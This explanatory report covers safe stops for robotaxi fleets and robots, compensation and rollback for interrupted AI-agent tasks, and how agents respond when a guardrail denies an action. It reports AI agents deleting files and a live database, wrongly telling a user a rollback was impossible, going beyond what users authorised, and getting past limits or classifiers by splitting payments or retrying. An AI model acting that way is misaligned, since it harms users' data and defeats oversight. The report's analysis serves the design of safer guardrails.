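### Why one safe stop does not make a thousand safe stops

An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can form. A company has 1,000 driverless cars, and its remote staff can clear 600 requests an hour. On a normal day the fleet sends 100 requests an hour. Then a power cut makes every car send three requests an hour, or 3,000 in total. The staff can still clear only 600, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour.

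The queue grows at that rate only while all the cars are still driving. A car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. Each car still driving sends 3 requests an hour, and the staff can clear 600 an hour, so the queue stops growing when 200 cars are driving. The other 800 are standing at junctions, and each waits on average 80 minutes (800/600 hours) for an answer.

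The same staff could have served a fleet of 200 cars in the same power cut without a lasting backlog. A company that tested its procedure with 150 cars would have found that it worked, but it would have failed with 1,000 of the same cars.

The calculation for a single car assumes a fixed waiting time, T. When many cars stop at once, T rises for all of them because they share the same remote staff, telephone lines and recovery crews. The danger per minute can also rise. An ambulance can get round one stationary car but may not get round several in a row, which can also block the crews coming to move them. After the San Francisco power cut, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire.

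Statistics from ordinary days are a poor guide to this risk. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stopped by a fault at any given moment. If the faults are independent, one car is stranded on average, and the chance of ten or more being stranded at once is about one in nine million. But a power cut, a faulty update or a failed data centre affects the whole fleet together, so the faults are not independent and the calculation does not apply. Software can overload a service in a similar way by sending too many repeat requests.

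### Baidu: a hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said the passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours.

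FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return, includes one passenger's account. According to the screen, staff would arrive within about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee and left the car. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days after the event, describes passengers who could not get help through the emergency button or the car's telephone and had to wait for the traffic police.

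Reports conflict on whether there were crashes. The column mentions several drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars and hit them from behind. But *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), by the news agency EFE in Infobae, reports no accidents or injuries. The police statement about injuries does not show which account is right, because minor collisions often injure nobody.

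There is still no official explanation of the cause. According to the column, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. That would fit a hundred cars stopping on the same evening. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised to publish the results of its investigation. In September, FintecDaily wrote that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

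If the column is right, each car did what its designers intended, and most of the cars may have reached a minimal risk condition as J3016 defines it, but the passengers were still in the middle of an urban expressway. A fair assessment would compare stopping there with what the cars could have done without the connection. If their own sensors and computers still worked, they could perhaps have driven to the next exit. If they depended on the cloud for something essential, driving on might have been worse, and the fault was that dependence.

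Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Regulators treated the event as a problem for the whole industry and stopped issuing new robotaxi licences from April, which prevented companies from expanding their fleets, starting trials or entering new cities. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an industry-wide safety review ended in late June and that permits resumed gradually afterwards. By August, people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could order robotaxis again.

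China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, which applies from 1 July 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the standard sets out when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how to carry it out. 凤凰网科技 reports that the version the drafters submitted for approval in June required the car's own system to control the situation reasonably when communication is unstable or remote help fails, and barred it from leaving the problem to remote staff.

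Shanghai has limited T directly since 30 October 2026. A company must send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Each remote safety officer may supervise one car, or up to three with approval. At three cars per officer, the fleet of 1,000 in the invented example would need at least 334 officers on duty.

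### Robots that fall when the power goes

A car at least stays upright when its motor stops. A two-legged robot balances by constantly making small corrections with the motors in its hips, knees and ankles. If someone cuts the power, the joints go slack and the robot falls. In a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from 4.8 metres. Anyone beside the robot may get hurt, and so may anyone lifting something with it.

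Conventional machine safety offers three kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, the IEC's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, numbers them as categories:

| Stop category | What happens | Result for a legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The robot falls |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under power, and then the power goes off | The robot can sit or kneel first |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest and the power stays on | The robot stands still, but has to keep balancing |

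The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 1 lets a legged robot sit down before its motors lose power, but sitting down takes time and requires working motors and balance software. If that software has failed and the robot is thrashing about, letting it fall may do less harm. Boston Dynamics' control software for its four-legged robot Spot has one setting that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle on the ground first.

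Standards bodies have begun to write rules for such machines. In 2025 ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. Defining the category by stability rather than by legs makes sense, because a robot that balances on two wheels also falls when it loses power. The same year, a study group on humanoid robots at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, recommended developing common measures of stability and tests for it. A test could measure, for example, how hard a push a robot can take while it is sitting down. Until such tests exist, the simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls.

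### When stopping is still the best choice

These cases don't support a general rule that a car should keep moving. A stationary car cannot run anybody over, and other drivers can usually see it and steer round it. If the forward sensors have failed on a city street, driving any further is risky. The Cruise car would have done much less harm by staying where it was. Waymo eventually took its cars out of traffic, though it chose where they parked and brought them back in stages. If the police account of Wuhan is complete, nobody was injured when a hundred cars stopped in traffic there at the same time.

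The alternative, a fail-operational design, is expensive. With two computers, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. Engineers therefore often use three, so that two can outvote the third, or two pairs that check themselves. The car also needs a second way to brake and steer, a second power supply, and enough sensors to reach the shoulder if some fail. These parts add weight, and they can fail too. If each computer develops a fault every 10,000 hours on average, a car with three will need a computer repaired about every 3,300 hours.

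Duplicate systems also don't protect against mistakes they share. Three computers running the Cruise software would probably all have made the same mistake of classifying the collision as a side impact. A second radio link is little help if both links connect to the same failed server.

Keeping enough people on call is also costly. To answer 3,000 requests an hour, the company in the invented example would need five times its current remote staff, who would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. It could instead limit how many cars it runs at once, or pay for cars that need less help. A cheaper option is to choose places along each route in advance where a car can wait without blocking anyone, and store their locations in the car so it can find them without a connection.

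## Blocks that interrupt a task halfway

A block can stop a software agent between two steps of a task that belong together. The harm then depends on which steps the agent has already taken and how hard they are to reverse.

### A cancelled flight and a denied replacement

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to move a business trip from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent cancels the €400 Tuesday ticket, and the airline refunds €340. The agent then tries to buy a €520 Thursday ticket, but a guardrail denies the payment because the traveller's employer caps each purchase at €500. The traveller now has no flight. The Tuesday flight still has seats, but they now cost €460, which is €120 more than the refund.

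| Course of events | Total spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the agent the task | €400 | Tuesday flight |
| The guardrail allows the purchase | €580 | Thursday flight |
| The guardrail denies it and nobody acts | €60 | No flight |
| The guardrail denies it and the traveller rebooks | €520 | Tuesday flight |

The guardrail's log records that it prevented one excessive payment. Compared with letting the purchase go ahead, the denial and the rebooking saved €60 but left the traveller booked for the wrong day. The attempt cost €120 and achieved nothing compared with never giving the agent the task.

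The same denial would have been harmless if the agent had worked in a different order. Some airlines and travel agencies hold a seat at a fixed price for a day or so. The agent could have held the Thursday seat, requested the €520 payment, and cancelled the Tuesday ticket only after the payment had gone through. The guardrail would still have denied the payment, but the traveller would have kept the Tuesday flight. The employer would also have had a day to approve an exception.

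Paying before cancelling can leave the traveller with two tickets if the cancellation fails, but that is usually easier to sort out than having none. If the guardrail denies one such purchase in 20, cancelling first costs an average of €6 per trip (€120/20), so a hold would be worth a fee of up to €6, or more if a missed meeting would be expensive.

The guardrail could also have prevented the problem by checking the plan before the agent cancelled anything. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) points out that existing policy software evaluates one request at a time and can only allow or deny it. Tallam proposes evaluating the whole plan first and adds six responses: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. In the trip example, the guardrail could have deferred the cancellation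 until the purchase had cleared.

So far Tallam has tested only the core of the policy software, not the full design with working agents. Checking a plan also helps less when the agent decides each step after seeing the result of the last, or when a fare rises from €490 to €520 between the check and the purchase.

### Transactions and sagas

Database engineers dealt with half-finished tasks long before AI agents existed. Their main solution is the atomic transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or don't take effect at all. To transfer €100 between two accounts, a bank's database has to subtract it from one and add it to the other. The database first writes both changes to a log, followed by an entry that marks the transfer as committed. If the power fails before that last entry is written, the database undoes any partial change when it restarts. If the power fails afterwards,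 the database uses the log to finish the transfer.

To make the trip change atomic, the airlines' booking systems and the employer's payment system would all have to take part in a procedure such as two-phase commit. A coordinating program first sends each system a request to prepare its part of the change and lock the seat or the money. If all of them can, the coordinator signals them to complete the change. If any cannot, they all release what they have locked, and nothing has changed. A denial in the first phase is harmless for the same reason that holding the Thursday seat would have worked.

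However, one slow participant keeps everyone else's seats and money locked, and few companies would let a stranger's AI agent lock their records. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long or heavily overlapping transactions can severely slow a system or set off chains of reversals.

The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, the saga, in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ. Each step is a small atomic transaction and has a compensation, C, which is a new action that offsets it. A saga ends in one of two ways:

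T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the first, every step succeeds. In the second, something prevents the step after Tⱼ, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent should cancel a car that is due to meet a flight before it cancels the flight.

In the trip example, T₁ cancels the Tuesday ticket and T₂ buys the Thursday one. When the guardrail denies T₂, the system runs C₁, which rebooks the Tuesday flight. The saga has ended as designed, but the employer has lost €120. Unlike an atomic transaction, a saga lets others see and react to the state between steps. Once the agent has cancelled the Tuesday ticket, the airline can raise the fare or sell the seat to someone else.

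A guardrail can also block a compensation. If the employer's limit had been €450, the guardrail would have denied the €460 rebooking too, and the saga could not have ended in either of the two ways. One remedy is to allow a rebooking above the limit if the log shows that the agent has just cancelled the same flight. The exception has to be narrow, or an agent could pass off almost any purchase as a repair.

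### Automatic compensation for agents

Programmers can write compensations in advance when they know the steps. An AI agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can write a complete recovery procedure beforehand. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, builds the procedure from a log of what the agent actually did:

1. RAC intercepts every tool call and records its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded.
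2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC tries it again.
3. If that does not help, RAC asks a language model for an alternative and tries that.
4. If the alternative fails too, RAC works backwards through the log. For each completed call it looks up the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and fills in details such as the booking reference from the log.
5. It adds a summary of all this to the agent's context, so that the agent knows where things stand.

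Developers can specify the pairs of tools in the agent's settings or in each tool's description. If neither contains a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, agents had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agents had to cancel the first two. A standard agent failed in all three attempts, as did the same agent with written instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the more capable GPT-5.4, all four failed every time.

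The differences were smaller on an established set of airline customer-service tasks. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of them, and the standard agent in 82%. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to get it to run. In another test, a simulation, their repaired version replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. At a real company, these would have been needless changes to its records.

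RAC has two limitations for blocked tasks. It reverses every completed step, including any that the user would have wanted to keep. And if it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. It does this because harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, have no compensation either, and an error message for every such action would make the system unusable. But a developer who lists "cancel flight" as the compensation for "book flight" may not think to list "book flight" as the compensation for "cancel flight". If the language model does not find it either, RAC will treat the cancelled Tuesday ticket as harmless and leave the traveller without a flight.

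RAC was also designed for faults, not for denials. If it were applied to the denied payment, a language model would use step 3 to look for another way to make the payment that the guardrail had just blocked.

### When nobody knows whether a step happened

If a guardrail denies an airline payment before it runs, no money has moved. If the agent sends the payment request and it times out without a reply, the outcome is uncertain. The request may never have reached the airline. The airline may have charged the card, but its reply was lost. Or the airline may still be processing the payment, which will go through in a minute. An operator who stops an agent mid-payment faces the same three possibilities.

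Trying again is safe only if the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Pressing a lift button is idempotent, and so is setting a seat preference to "aisle", but buying a ticket is not. Many payment services make purchases idempotent with a key, a unique code that the buyer's software attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without charging the card again.

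Services keep the keys that identify repeated requests for only a limited time, so a retry that was safe in the morning may buy a second ticket the next day. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) points out that ordinary software resends the same request, while a language model writes a new one that may differ in wording or content. A key computed from the changed request will not match the original. It is safer for software outside the model to create and store one key for each intended purchase.

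Asking the airline whether the ticket exists does not always show whether the purchase failed, either. The answer may be "no" because the request failed or because the airline is still processing it. If the airline is still processing the request and the agent buys again, it ends up with two tickets.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested software for such situations. It keeps a list of every state the outside services could be in, given their replies so far. It can then query a service, wait, retry, take a compensating action or hand the case to a human, but it rejects any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate charge, in even one of the listed states. It counts a task as complete only if it is complete in every listed state.

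Zhu and colleagues first compared five strategies on 37 simulated cases, such as billing, stock updates and partly finished batches. Stopping immediately completed only the two cases that were already complete at the start. Each of the other four strategies completed 28, handed six to a human and left three unresolved, without adding any violations. Elaborate planning saved only 4 of 192 units of simulated fees compared with simple rules, and took nearly 70 times as much computing time to choose its actions.

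In a second experiment, two small language models chose the actions themselves, with the same safety check in place. They completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 without it. The check rejected 123 unsafe proposals when the models had the advice and 317 when they did not. Without the check, many of these proposals could have become duplicate or unauthorised actions.

These results are evidence against stopping automatically after a timeout, but only where the agent knows a lot about the services it uses. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and gave the software a list of every way each service could fail, including the possible delays. A real airline is unlikely to supply such a list. The cases in the second experiment also came from task families the team had used during development.

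### A failed step that looked like a success

An agent may also miss a clear enough sign of failure. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity company, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. He wrote a first-hand account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the user name anuraag2601. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) reports that he confirmed writing it when a journalist contacted him through a matching profile on X.

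Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly reconstructs what happened next from the transcript. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist. Then it listed the contents of the old folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.

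Each move overwrote the previous file, so only the last one survived, according to *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a report in the AI Incident Database. When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder it had never created.

Gupta attributed the failure to the agent never checking whether the new folder existed. The agent did check the old folder, but this was useless because that folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived or vanished. If the agent had looked at the destination after the first move, it could have found the mistake before the next move overwrote anything. Nothing suggests that a guardrail caused this failure, but an agent that mistook a denial for a success would likewise carry on with steps that depend on one that never happened.

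Agents can also be wrong about whether they can undo the damage. Vanlightly describes another case from the same month, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to depend on backups and controls outside the agent, since the confusion that caused the damage can also cause the agent to fail at repairing it.

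Newer models still make such mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining why GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files. In most cases, the users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can reach. The model attempted to set up a temporary folder but mistakenly deleted the user's home folder.

Wang and colleagues found cases in which a block led to a false result. They searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent, and this crashed the run. In 25 of these, the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The tasks were ordinary research questions, so the filter probably rejected the requests by mistake.

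A user would have received an answer with no sign that a filter had interrupted the work. The people who compiled the logs also missed the interruptions, and blamed 21 of the 25 failures on another agent, usually the one browsing the web. The figures cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often filters interrupt agents in general.

### Rolling back to a history that never happened

Many agent tools offer rollback, which restores an earlier saved state (a checkpoint) instead of adding a compensating action. This can work very well for a program that only edits its own files. Companies evidently need to undo agents' actions often, as 79% of respondents had reversed one in a 2026 survey commissioned by Kore.ai, which sells agent software.

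A checkpoint contains only what the tool's designers chose to save. Suppose the traveller's employer rolls the agent back to a checkpoint from just before the cancellation. The agent's notes now list the Tuesday flight as booked, but the airline has cancelled it. This mismatch did not exist before the rollback. If the traveller asks, the agent will say the flight is still booked.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, identify five ways a rollback can go wrong even when it restores the checkpoint perfectly. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent tools, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome.

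| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the task needs | The agent has approved a settings file, but a crash replaces the file with an unchecked version | 67% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The agent's notes record that the tests passed, but the restored code is older than the repair they tested | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | The list of people who receive confidential documents includes an employee who has since left | 11% |
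| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests finds a fault the first time and misses it the second | 68% |
| The checkpoint predates an action that had outside effects | The agent requests a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it | 2% |

These figures are the shares of runs that contained a hazard, whether or not an accident followed. An AI system decided which mismatches could matter, and the team checked its findings by hand. The 2% in the last row is low because few of the benchmark tasks involve outside services. The share would presumably be much higher for an agent that books travel.

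Copying more of the system solves part of the problem. E2B, one of the five tools, saves the files and memory of the agent's entire virtual computer, and Wu and colleagues found no cases of the first two kinds there. The airline's database is outside that computer, so the copy can't include it.

An agent could try to avoid repeating outside actions by recording each one, either before or after acting. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 simulated payments, messages and other changes, interrupting the agent between the two steps each time. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 cases because the restored agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. When it recorded first, recovery failed in 93 cases because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. The researchers forced the interruption at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often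 it happens. The results do show that neither order solves the problem and that the outside service has to help, for example by accepting idempotency keys.

Rollback may also restore the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs in detail. The model classified 35 as cases where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough, and 56 as faults in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, which the restored agent would have repeated. Even if the airline reinstated the Tuesday ticket at no charge, the travel agent, with the same plan, would cancel it again and reach the same spending limit.

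### What an agent can undo

It would help to know before each step whether the agent could undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Searching for flights | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file that has a backup | Act, then notify |
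| R2, compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Buying a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will work | Emailing a contract to the wrong client | Never act alone |

Cancelling the Tuesday ticket belongs in R3, even though the agent can rebook, because the cost of an R2 recovery has to be known in advance and nobody knows what the fare will be in an hour. The agent should have asked before cancelling, when the traveller could have blocked the cancellation at no cost.

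According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have fully recorded the earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Disclosure always fails the third requirement. Deleting the misdirected contract from the client's inbox does not make the client forget the price in it, and a backup restores only the sender's own data.

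Restoring a file exactly can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent changed a file, somebody else later edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the original version. This erased the other person's work in all four test files. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a human to resolve.

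The same action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a simple form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a more elaborate editor. Stopping an agent by closing its browser may therefore destroy a half-written form or leave it intact, depending on software that the person stopping it knows nothing about.

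The classes are still hard to apply consistently. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and the result matched the draft classification for only 75 of them. Asking before every action with serious consequences also causes many interruptions. Of the 203 tools with effects in the draft classification, 115 are in R4. In recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, a version of the scheme that also checks for data leaks would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule of asking before every change.

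### Who pays for the undo

Even a successful undo usually loses someone money or time. In the trip example, the airline keeps €60 of the original fare and then sells the same seat again for €60 more. The employer pays the extra €120, and the traveller loses the time it takes to rebook. If the Tuesday flight has sold out in the meantime, the traveller cannot rebook it and may miss the meeting.

Safer methods also have drawbacks, often for other people. An airline that holds a seat for a day cannot sell it to anyone else, so it has good reason to charge for holds or limit them. A hotel that receives an automatic cancellation at ten in the evening may be left with an empty room. Handing the case to a human takes staff time and works only if someone responds before the fare rises again.

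In this example, the employer set the spending limit and also pays for the failed change, so it has a reason to make the agent buy before cancelling. A consumer using a travel app is in a weaker position if the app's developer sets the limit and the consumer pays the €120. Making the developer pay would encourage it to put the steps in a safer order, but might also tempt it to raise the limit, since an allowed payment never leaves a task half finished. A narrower rule would make the developer pay only when a different order of steps would have avoided the loss.

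## What AI agents do after an action is denied

A guardrail can deny an action without ending the task. In the travel example, after the guardrail denies the €520 payment, the agent is still instructed to move the trip to Thursday, so it will usually try something else.

### From a denial to the next action

When a guardrail denies a tool call, a message goes into the agent's context in place of the result the call would have returned, and the model reads that message before it proposes another call.

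The denial message may be a bare error code or may give a reason and suggest an alternative. Either way, it appears in the same place as everyday errors, such as a mistyped file name or a server that is briefly down. Agents are good at getting past such errors, and they may treat a denial the same way.

The agent has roughly five options:

| Next move | After the denied €520 payment | When it makes sense |
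|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Submit the same payment again | A passing fault caused the denial |
| Find a compliant route | Buy a €480 ticket for a later flight on Thursday | The traveller would accept that flight |
| Work around the limit | Split the fare into two payments below €500 | Almost never |
| Escalate | Ask the employer to approve an exception | Somebody can answer in time |
| Halt | End the task and report what has happened so far | Nothing is half finished |

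A guardrail that checks each payment separately would allow both the cheaper ticket, which serves the purpose of the employer's limit, and the fare split across several payments, which defeats it. A log that shows one denial followed by permitted actions could therefore describe either case.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and people who see too many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges each action in the user's place.

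Low-risk steps, such as reading files or editing the project's own code, run without a classifier check. The classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad decision.

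When Claude Code denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process, which can leave a task half finished.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. Its two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. They missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved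 by the user.

A false-block rate of 0.4% matters more in long sessions. If p is the chance of a false block per harmless action and n is the number of actions checked, then:

Chance of at least one false block = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.4% of safe actions are wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. If every denial ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail even though the agent had done nothing dangerous. Under deny-and-continue, where the agent keeps working after a denial, a false block usually requires one retry.

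The formula assumes that false blocks are independent, but they probably are not, because a classifier that misjudges one command is likely to misjudge similar ones. The errors will therefore be concentrated in fewer sessions. Three independent false blocks in a row would happen only about once in 16 million tries, so an agent that reaches the limit of three has almost certainly met a lasting obstacle, such as a task that requires something the classifier will not allow. Handing over to a human then makes sense, whether the denials were right or wrong.

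Letting the agent continue after a denial also adds risk. Suppose an agent responds to each denial with an equally dangerous variant, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt. The chance that a dangerous action gets through before the third denial would be 43% (1 − 0.83³). Ending the task at the first denial would keep that chance at 17%. Real agents often choose something safer after a denial, so the calculation only shows why the design needs a limit on denials.

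Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape one of the company's test environments. As well as blocking the action, the classifier ends the task and alerts a human. A false block wastes one test run, while a missed attempt could let the model reach somebody else's computers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports newer figures for auto mode. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate exercise with artificial attacks, the safety company Apollo Research helped cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Both tests used different dangers from the 52 overeager actions,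 so their results do not replace the 17% figure for those actions. The article gives no new false-block rate, so 0.4% remains the latest.

It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial of any kind. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, a session would need only 26 checked actions to have a 10% chance of a false block. Gusto's sessions may be short, or the blocks may bunch together as described above.

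In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do. Without the denial, a confidential report could have become public, with no reliable way to take it back.

### Auto-review in Cursor

The coding tool Cursor has a similar design. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier also gives the agent an explanation when it blocks an action, so the agent can often narrow the action or choose another tool without interrupting the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files in the project to check what a script would do before allowing the agent to run it.

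Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, including dangerous actions that it was right to block. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless, so the 4% can't be compared directly with the 0.4% for Anthropic's auto mode, which is the share of harmless actions that its classifier blocks.

About 7% of chats in Auto-review interrupt the user at least once. This suggests that agents resolve many blocks by themselves, but the figure doesn't show how. The user would not be interrupted whether an agent chose a safer method or found a risky one that the classifier missed.

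Repeating a denied action can also succeed by chance. When Gomes and McPeak's team ran the same test case several times, the classifier sometimes allowed it in six runs and blocked it in four. The team treated this as a sign that the instructions were vague and tightened them. When a classifier is that inconsistent, an agent that retries a blocked action has a good chance of having it allowed, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the block.

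### What the message tells the agent

Both companies tell the agent why an action was denied because they expect it to choose a better next step. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation. The researchers wrote the rules for customer-service agents in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and built a guardrail that checks every tool call against them. Five Qwen models each handled 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks under every condition.

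After a denial, the agent in one condition was told only that the call had not run. In another condition, it was also told which rule the call had broken and given a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange first.

| Measure | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went ahead properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
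| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanations reduced repetition. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without explanations, and 144 calls for 104 actions with them.

The recovery rate of 9.1% counts only cases in which the agent met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully. The rate should be far below 100%, because some of the denied actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, were against the rules whatever the agent did first, and the right response was to give them up.

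The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with explanations, completing 71.2% of its tasks compared with 75.9% with bare denials. However, in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved with bare denials but failed with explanations, it received no denials during the failed run, so the explanations cannot have caused those failures. Without a guardrail, the five models completed 72.7% of tasks but carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. The guardrail prevented every action that broke its formal rules.

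Sankar and colleagues also searched for corrected versions of 252 calls that the guardrail had denied because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong card. The search found a permitted version for 88 of them, typically in about two milliseconds. They ran the search after the tasks ended, so the agents never saw the corrections.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a permitted alternative during the task. The system turns a company's written procedures into formal rules and works out which next steps can still lead to a compliant result. In the paper's example, an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without the distance check that the travel policy requires before any booking. MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and supplies the exact call that checks the distance.

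A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 34% without MENTOR and 61% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, while Haiku rose only from 23% to 26%, well within the margin of error.

Guardrails that only judged the agent's calls helped less than MENTOR, often because agents kept repeating blocked calls. On one group of tasks, Google's Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a guardrail, 28% with the competing guardrail DynaGuard, and 72% with MENTOR. On retail tasks, DynaGuard made little difference to the same model.

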